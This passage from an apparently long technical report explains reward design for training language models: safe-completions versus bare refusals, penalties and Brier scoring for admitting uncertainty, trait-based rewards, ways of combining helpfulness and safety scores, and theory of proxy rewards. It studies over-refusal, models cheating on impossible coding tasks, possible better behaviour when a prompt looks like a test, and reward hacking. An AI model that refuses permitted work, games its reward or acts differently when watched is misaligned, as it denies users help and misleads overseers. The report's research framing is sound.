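| Withholds the figures, points to fireworks standards and offers a checklist for suppliers | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

GPT-5's actual reply resembled the last of these. The bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores almost as badly as the dangerous answer, so a model can no longer score well simply by refusing. Without the credit for indirect help, every safe answer to a forbidden request would score close to zero, and a slightly unsafe one could easily score higher.

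OpenAI also changed its policy on crime, which now depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier rather than on whether the request seeks instructions. The model may now describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. Intent still counts if the user states it, so the model should refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information is otherwise permitted.

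Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training twice. The first comparison was a controlled experiment with two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, is more realistic, but it is confounded by the other differences between those models. The table shows the verdicts of human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, on prompts about illicit behaviour.

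| Verdict | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

An automated grader also scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, counting only safe answers. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions raised the score by more than a point on malicious prompts. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1, safety information 2 and a useful alternative 3. The human comparisons are better evidence that people find such answers more useful.

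The unsafe answers that remained were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

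Later researchers have also tried to make refusals more useful without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method that shifts the model's internal activations towards safe content as it writes. The paper's own method keeps the decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

### Making it pay to admit uncertainty

A confident false answer can do harm even when the request is innocent. Most rewards that check correctness encourage such answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing raises its average score even if p is 1%.

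If a wrong answer costs w instead, the average reward for answering is

p − w(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). With w = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With w = 3, the threshold is 75%, and with w = 9 it is 90%. Developers can work backwards from the harm an error would do. If a wrong dose is three times as bad as a correct one is good, w should be 3.

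The penalty changes which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose that two of eight answers to a question are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". Without a penalty, the mean is 0.25, and the wrong and "I don't know" answers are equally far below it. With w = 3, the mean is (2 − 12) ÷ 8 = −1.25. Before they are divided by the standard deviation, the advantages are +2.25 for right answers, +1.25 for "I don't know" and −1.75 for wrong answers.

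A large penalty for wrong answers encourages too much abstaining, much as a crude safety reward encourages too much refusing. With w = 3, a model that is right 70% of the time on every question averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it would score higher by saying "I don't know" every time. It might then stop attempting answers it could learn from.

Another option is to have the model state its confidence q as a probability and to score that too. Let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be

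R = C − (q − C)².

The squared term is the Brier score. The average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², and its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average is highest when the model states q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it states a confidence of 60%, but only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model still gains by being right more often. Both methods need a way to check the answer, so they are limited to the same kinds of question as other verifiable rewards.

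### Rewarding beneficial traits

Scoring honesty in open-ended conversation requires written criteria and a judge. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested rewards of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, care about risks and corrigibility (remaining open to correction). A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in twelve areas, such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, the user can't find a medical trial that the assistant had cited and asks whether it exists. A good answer withdraws the claim, invents no new sources and accurately summarises the evidence.

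These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, the trait model. A baseline model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The trait model scored better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other topics. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the trait model did significantly worse on three.

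Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait model did on seven. The gains therefore came from the reward function, not the choice of prompts.

In another test, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain over all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added data concerned programming. Training on good behaviour in one area can apparently improve behaviour in others, just as earlier work had shown that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make a model misbehave much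 more widely.

The trait model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary chat. Refusals don't account for all the gains, because the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model had refused. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users. This could mean that the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or that real conversations are less difficult.

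The trait model resisted some attempts to corrupt it. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average health score by 0.25 and the trait model's by 0.12. Further training on bad medical advice also harmed the trait model less than the model it was compared with, but that model had not yet had any reward training, so reward training of any kind might have had the same effect.

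OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own version. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with GRPO for 100 steps of 32 prompts and 16 answers each, and published their code, data and trained models. As in OpenAI's main results, the model improved on the traits in areas left out of training and on other alignment benchmarks, and became harder to corrupt through instructions. Results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. The only clear success was on an OpenAI model, so the effect may also depend on earlier training that OpenAI's models share.

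Jagadeesh and colleagues do not regard their fifteen traits as a complete account of good behaviour, and say that society should help decide which values AI systems embody. They cite earlier work in which training on a single principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly generalised beyond a hand-written list of problems. It is therefore still unclear how detailed the written standard needs to be.

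### Adding, multiplying and limiting

Developers who score helpfulness and safety separately have to combine the two scores into one reward. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while answer B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety.

| Way of combining the scores | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness + 0.5 × safety | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Helpfulness + 1 × safety | 1.10 | 1.40 |
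| Helpfulness × safety | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness if safety is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A weighted sum fixes how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. B scores 0.4 lower on helpfulness and 0.7 higher on safety, so with a helpfulness weight of 1, B gets the higher total once the safety weight exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57. At any finite safety weight, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh a given amount of harm, unless the maximum helpfulness score is too low for that. Rule-based rewards are weighted sums whose weights are fitted to rank examples correctly.

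When the two scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness adds less to the reward the lower the safety score is, and nothing if the safety score is zero. This doesn't give safety absolute priority. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.5, while a much safer answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 0.95 gets only 0.475. A gate, as in the last row, does impose a strict minimum for safety. But it gives zero both to an answer just below the minimum and to a catastrophic one, so when every sampled answer fails, training can't favour the less harmful ones.

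Products and sums are also sensitive to different changes in the scales. Adding 1 to every safety score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers, but it changes the products to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for A and 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 for B, so A now ranks higher. A product therefore needs a safety score with a meaningful zero, which a reward model fitted only to comparisons doesn't provide.

*Safe RLHF* instead sets a limit d on the average cost and maximises helpfulness within it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective, before any KL penalty, as the average of

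R(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a safety weight that the program adjusts during training. The update in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, is

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ,

where α is a step size and J is a running estimate of the average cost, measured here from the limit. If λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, then λ rises to e^0.05 ≈ 1.05. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the program also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so at λ = 4 the reward has 20% of the weight and the cost 80%.

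If the cost is 1 minus the safety score, answer A has a cost of 0.8 and answer B has a cost of 0.1. Suppthe limit on the average cost is 0.3. When λ is below 0.57, the model should always give A, and when it is above 0.57, always B. The best policy within the limit gives A in two cases out of seven, because (2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 7 = 0.3. The multiplier that supports this policy is 0.57, where both answers have the same weighted sum. The constraint therefore amounts to a weighted sum whose weight the developers don't have to guess, but it permits the dangerous answer 29% of the time.

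The average cost can also be low even when rare failures are severe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to the method. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean. SafeDPO uses supervised learning, as direct preference optimisation does, to pursue the same constrained goal. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

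### Why the stated weights can mislead

Helpfulness and safety scores often come from different networks with different scales, so developers may normalise each score before adding them, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on which answer wins. Dividing by the standard deviations σ_h and σ_s gives

h ÷ σ_h + w s ÷ σ_s = (1 ÷ σ_h) × (h + w (σ_h ÷ σ_s) s).

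The effective safety weight is therefore w × σ_h ÷ σ_s. If A and B are the only answers in the group, σ_h is 0.2 and σ_s is 0.35, so a stated weight of 1 acts like a weight of 0.57. The two answers then tie, although an unnormalised sum with the same stated weight scores B clearly higher.

When a program normalises within each prompt's group of answers, as GRPO does, the effective weight of safety also differs from prompt to prompt. On a harmless request for a recipe, σ_h might be 0.2 and σ_s only 0.01, because the safety scores barely vary. The safety weight is then multiplied by 20, and tiny errors by the safety grader count as much as real differences in the quality of the recipe. On a dangerous request, where safety matters more, σ_h might also be 0.2 but σ_s 0.4, which halves the weight. Adding the raw scores first and normalising only the total avoids this, because both scores are divided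 by the same number. Normalising over the whole training set also keeps the weights equal across prompts, but if the program keeps updating the standard deviations, safety gains weight as the model's answers become more uniformly safe.

The same problem arises among the criteria of a rubric. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. If a judge is certain whether an answer contains an apology but unsure whether its advice is dangerous, the apology criterion will have more influence, even if the developers weight the two equally.

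Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain usually made the results worse. On one dataset, the reward ranked 75.3% of the groups of answers entirely correctly before rescaling and 70.3% after, even though they used the true labels to rescale the raw scores. This is partly because criteria with small gains are often ones that the judge can't assess well, and dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors.

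In any case, criteria should not have equal influence if some matter more than others. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of an answer that names the wrong capital of France but has a heading and a friendly closing. With three equally weighted criteria, it gets two-thirds of the marks, while a correct answer without the heading and closing gets one-third. They have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and derive the weights from those comparisons. If the model judges correctness more important than each of the others, and developers set the ratio at 3, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer then scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. Across six sets of human preferences, weights chosen this way predicted the preferred answer better than equal weights did.

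Fan and colleagues leave the gains unequal but cap how far any one criterion can separate two answers' scores. This method ranked answers better than the others they tested and produced the best writing model after GRPO training. However, a cap could be a mistake for a safety criterion, because developers may want one dangerous sentence to outweigh a dozen good qualities. They would then have to exempt that criterion from the cap or use it as a gate.

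## What makes one reward function better than another

Training on a proxy reward assumes that if the proxy is a good stand-in for the intended reward, raising the average of one should raise the average of the other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states this premise explicitly. Whether it is true depends on what "good" means. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the intended reward ranks answers. Even a proxy that preserves this order can mislead training.

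| Answer | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

This proxy ranks all three answers correctly. Suppose a model gives the good answer 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time, so it averages 0.7 on both rewards. If training makes it always give the middling answer, the proxy average rises to 0.9 and the intended average falls to 0.5. With enough further training, the model should eventually give only the good answer, but real training often stops earlier. To guarantee that the intended average never falls when the proxy average rises, the proxy must rank whole policies correctly, including those that mix good and bad answers. Developers can't check this for a real model, so they measure something simpler.

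### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench 2

Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a reward function scores the better answer higher. Some benchmarks compare answers in pairs, while others offer one good answer and several worse ones, and count a success only if the good answer scores above all the others. Developers need only labels for which answer is better, so they can measure ranking accuracy without knowing what numerical reward each answer should get.

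*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the current standard test for reward models, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, called Ties, contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer, such as red, over another. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

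The highest-scoring reward model in the 2025 RewardBench 2 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

Written guidance can make a judge much more accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 example cases from each area to develop reusable instructions for comparing answers, then added them to the judge's prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 86.8%, excluding Ties and the cases used to write the guidance. Without Ties, Skywork's average would be 84.7%, so the two models are probably close in accuracy. Rubrics that a model wrote separately for each prompt, before seeing the answers,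 helped much less. They raised DeepSeek's accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 57.0% to 50.6%, often because the rubric omitted the criterion that distinguished the answers or required an irrelevant one.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Ranking accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Suppose two proxies score the same three answers, and each gets one pair in the wrong order.

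| Answer | Intended reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both proxies rank two of the three pairs correctly. An unrestricted model that maximises proxy A always gives the good answer, while one that maximises proxy B always gives the middling answer. Checking only which answer each proxy scores highest would reveal this difference.

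However, A is not better for every model. Suppose the starting model gives the good answer 1% of the time and the other two equally often. Its average score under proxy A is about 0.26, so the bad answer, which scores 0.5, is above average. The model gives that answer far more often than the good one, so training at first mainly replaces middling answers with bad ones. Under proxy B, training replaces bad answers with middling ones. A developer limited to a short training run would do better with B.

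### Which answers gain probability

Shang and colleagues analyse this kind of interaction between the reward and the starting model. They consider a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers. In the simplest version of their setting, each answer y has its own adjustable number s(y), called a logit, and the model gives that answer with probability

π(y) = exp(s(y)) ÷ Σ exp(s(z)), where the sum covers all answers z.

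Raising s(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces the probability of every other answer z at the rate π(y)π(z). The effect on the average reward J is therefore

∂J/∂s(y) = π(y)R(y) − π(y) Σ π(z)R(z) = π(y)(R(y) − J).

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage. Training changes each logit in proportion to this derivative, which is the answer's current probability times its advantage. A rare answer's logit therefore changes slowly, even if its reward is high. An answer gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth of all the logits.

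For example, suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a middling answer has 0.8, and 79 bad answers have −1 each. Shang and colleagues use these reward values in their simulations, but the probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Starting probability | Push with correct rewards | Push if the middling answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Middling | 0.20 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
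| Each bad answer | 0.01 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With correct rewards, the push on the middling answer is about 17 times as strong as the push on the best one. The best answer's push is below the weighted average of 0.054, so it initially loses probability even though it has the highest score. Once the model gives the middling answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so progress almost stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the middling answer −1, the best answer gains probability from the start.

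Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, escaping the middling answer takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), compared with at most order 1/p when the proxy gives the middling answer the lowest score. The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is about 3 when p is one in a million. These are bounds, so the true ratio may be larger.

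### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues define a reward error as any difference between the proxy and the intended reward, and classify errors by their effect on how fast the intended reward rises.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can end up at the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | The model can stall at the bad answer |
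| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the starting model's average | Benign | The answer attracts no probability |
| A very unlikely answer gets the wrong score | Benign | Its push is close to zero |
| A middling answer that is more likely than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial | The model avoids stalling there |

The benign cases have exceptions. A score below the average does harm if the answer is actually the best one, because training then suppresses it. The table also assumes that answers don't affect each other much. In the fuller version of the model, answers share features, so changing the logit of one answer also changes the logits of similar ones. Learning a middling answer may then help the model reach the best one, as when an incomplete proof shares most of its steps with a complete one. If the two answers have opposing features, the model takes longer to reach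 the best answer and may never do so.

The classification doesn't mean that developers should add errors to their rewards, because to add a beneficial error they would have to know which answers are middling and that the model already gives the best answer sometimes. If the model never gives the best answer, penalising the middling one removes the only improvement available.

### When partial credit slows learning

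Developers can apply this theory to partial credit for partly correct answers. If only a fully correct answer is useful, the intended reward is 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, so partial credit is a reward error. Suppose a prompt has two constraints, and the model meets the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. It meets both in 1.6% of its answers and only the easy one in 78.4%.

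With half a point per constraint, the average reward is 0.41. Answers that meet only the easy constraint have an advantage of 0.09, and those that meet both have an advantage of 0.59. If we treat each kind of answer as a single answer, the pushes are 0.784 × 0.09 ≈ 0.071 and 0.016 × 0.59 ≈ 0.009, so training mostly reinforces answers that meet only the easy constraint. With an all-or-nothing reward, only answers that meet both constraints score above average. But about 88% of groups of eight answers would then contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

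Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added two constraints to ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb, and used the same two throughout each dataset. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the model initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

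There were exceptions when the starting probabilities were very unequal. In some of these cases, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a single competition problem also favoured partial credit. They gave credit for successive steps of one solution, so an answer that earned some credit was probably closer to full success, whereas an answer that starts with a verb is not obviously closer to meeting an unrelated constraint. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which developers used partial credit to get the first successes and then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. This did better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

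### Measuring only the errors that matter

Shang and colleagues used their classification to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the language model's average for that prompt, since such answers should not become more likely. Another variant gives more weight to comparisons between answers the model is likely to produce.

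They tested these measures on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one with 13 reward models and used another, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the intended reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest gains. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

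The rank correlations with the gains were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models for each language model, chance could easily shift a correlation by 0.3, so the improvement is suggestive at best. All the measures were much worse at predicting the gains when calculated on RewardBench 2 instead of examples from the training prompts.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only one prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples and uses a neural network in which prompts affect each other. The theory also scores only complete answers, so it leaves out conversations and rewards for individual steps. Their experiments suggest some conclusions carry over, but the weak correlations show the theory omits much of what determines success. Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons: rankings contain only coarse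 information about the intended reward, and benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers.

### Accurate rewards that barely separate answers

Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores a good, a middling and a bad answer 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, but it produces much smaller advantages. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores of answers sampled from the model in training. If the model in training gives those three answers equally often, the variance is about 0.00007 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

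The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the reward's variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. This limit applies to both the intended reward and the proxy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow if its scores differ only among answers that the language model almost never gives.

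Multiplying all the scores by 50 would remove the problem in the example above, so variance is a useful comparison between reward models only when they use a common scale. Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models before comparing them. GRPO also corrects for a uniformly small scale, but this magnifies any noise in the scores along with the real differences.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B using reward models that had learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. ArmoRM again provided the intended reward. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with little separation by compressing the intended reward without changing its ranking of answers.

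| Reward function | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, little separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Intended reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

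The perfectly accurate reward model with little separation raised the intended reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised the intended reward faster than training on the intended reward did. After one pass, the gain in intended reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects the design of the experiment.

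Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs, where an inaccurate proxy's early advantage can disappear. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers but low accuracy on Pythia's worked poorly for training. They also compared four public reward models on several starting models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in intended reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting model.

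### Can any imperfect proxy be safe?

A proxy would be completely safe if no change to the policy could raise the proxy average while lowering the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

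where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' averages under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy reward gives a point only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, the two rewards are unhackable. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, they become hackable, because the proxy then gives a higher score to a clean attic than to a clean bedroom and kitchen.

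Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and does nothing the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every time is worth 2 to the owner but only 1 under the proxy, so the two rewards now disagree about which behaviour is better.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which every probability can vary slightly in any direction. On such a set, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same average score. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid this result, because these sets also contain open regions.

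The reason is geometric. For a single prompt, the average reward is a linear function of the answer probabilities, so policies with equal averages lie on parallel lines or planes. If the lines for the two rewards run in different directions, some small change in the probabilities crosses one set of lines upwards and the other downwards. For complete answers to a set of prompts, the only safe proxies that are not constant therefore have the form

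proxy(x, y) = a × R(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0,

where R is the intended reward. These are the harmless changes from earlier in the report, a common scale and a constant for each prompt. The proxy at the start of this section does not have this form, since it moves the middling answer from halfway up the scale to nine-tenths.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A language model doesn't strictly meet the condition about open sets, because it has far fewer parameters than possible answers and so can't vary every probability independently. But this does little to prevent two rewards from ranking policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalises the theorem using gradients. If some direction raises one average and lowers the other, the two rewards rank a pair of nearby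 policies in opposite orders. The same reasoning applies to a network's parameters, where such a direction exists whenever the gradients of the two averages are both nonzero and don't point in exactly the same direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks all policies identically to the intended reward nor treats them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this result, which fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. Even when such a proxy exists, developers still need a way to find it.

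Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about two policies, however small the disagreement and however unlikely training is to reach those policies. It also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly under the proxy. In their example, a dishwashing agent could solve climate change and its reward would not reflect this, but the agent was never going to discover how by learning to wash dishes. A proxy is hackable if some improvement in its score would do harm, but training may well not find such an improvement.

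*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It covers only proxies that correlate with the intended reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and counts such a proxy as hackable if its best policy earns less intended reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the good answer 20% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time, for an intended average of 0.4. Proxy B, which swaps the upper two answers, correlates positively with the intended reward, and its best policy averages 0.5, so it is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under this one. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to a developer's question of whether training will make the model worse. However, it considers only the proxy's best policy, which training may never reach.

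### Small errors and large losses

A reward model is not necessarily safe to use just because its average error is very small. Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state in the title of a paper that Shang and colleagues cite. Regret is the difference between the intended reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy that training produces.

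Suppose developers test a reward model on answers sampled from the starting model. It correctly gives nearly all of them 0.5, but gives 1 to a worthless answer that should score 0 and makes up 0.1% of the sample. The average error is 0.001. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average score always gives the worthless answer, so the average intended reward falls from about 0.5 to 0. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy gives that answer 0.7% of the time at β = 0.25, 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05.

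If every possible answer makes up at least a share m of the test data and the proxy's average error is ε, its error on any one answer is at most ε ÷ m. The answer it scores highest is then guaranteed to be at most 2ε ÷ m worse than the best one. But any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so m is tiny, and the guarantee is useful only if ε is even smaller.

This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on unlikely answers are benign. The difference is how long training lasts, since an error that is harmless in a short run may become disastrous in a long one. The longer the training, the lower the starting probability their proof allows on the wrongly scored answers. In a simple case, keeping the effect on the policy below 1% requires a starting probability under about one in a million for one unit of training time, and under about 4 in 100 billion for two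 units.

Some errors in a reward function are much less dangerous than others. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers a proxy that equals the intended reward plus independent random noise. If the intended reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in intended reward. Choosing high-scoring answers therefore still improves the intended reward, but on average by only half as much as it improves the score. A reward function's average error doesn't show whether it comes from this kind of noise or from a single large error that training can exploit.

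### Testing the reward with the model and the algorithm

The quality of a reward function therefore depends on the starting model and the training algorithm as well as on the scores. This explains why benchmarks predict success at some uses of a reward model better than at others. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, as Razin and colleagues note. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other benchmarks.

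For training with PPO, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying poor reward models. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, so a higher score made little difference once a reward model was reasonably good. Some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although that model and Tülu 3 share a base model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also gave worse results.

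Other benchmarks have had similar difficulty predicting results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, the highest of the three benchmarks it compared.

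The most direct test of a reward function is to train a model on it and evaluate the result. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that the outcome may depend on the algorithm, the network and the amount of computation. If human approval supplies both the reward and the evaluation, the evaluation may also miss whatever the reward missed. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

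## What happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

Early in training, the proxy reward and the intended reward usually rise together. Over-optimisation begins when the intended reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. In the studies that regraded rubric-trained models with a stronger judge, it began after a few hundred steps.

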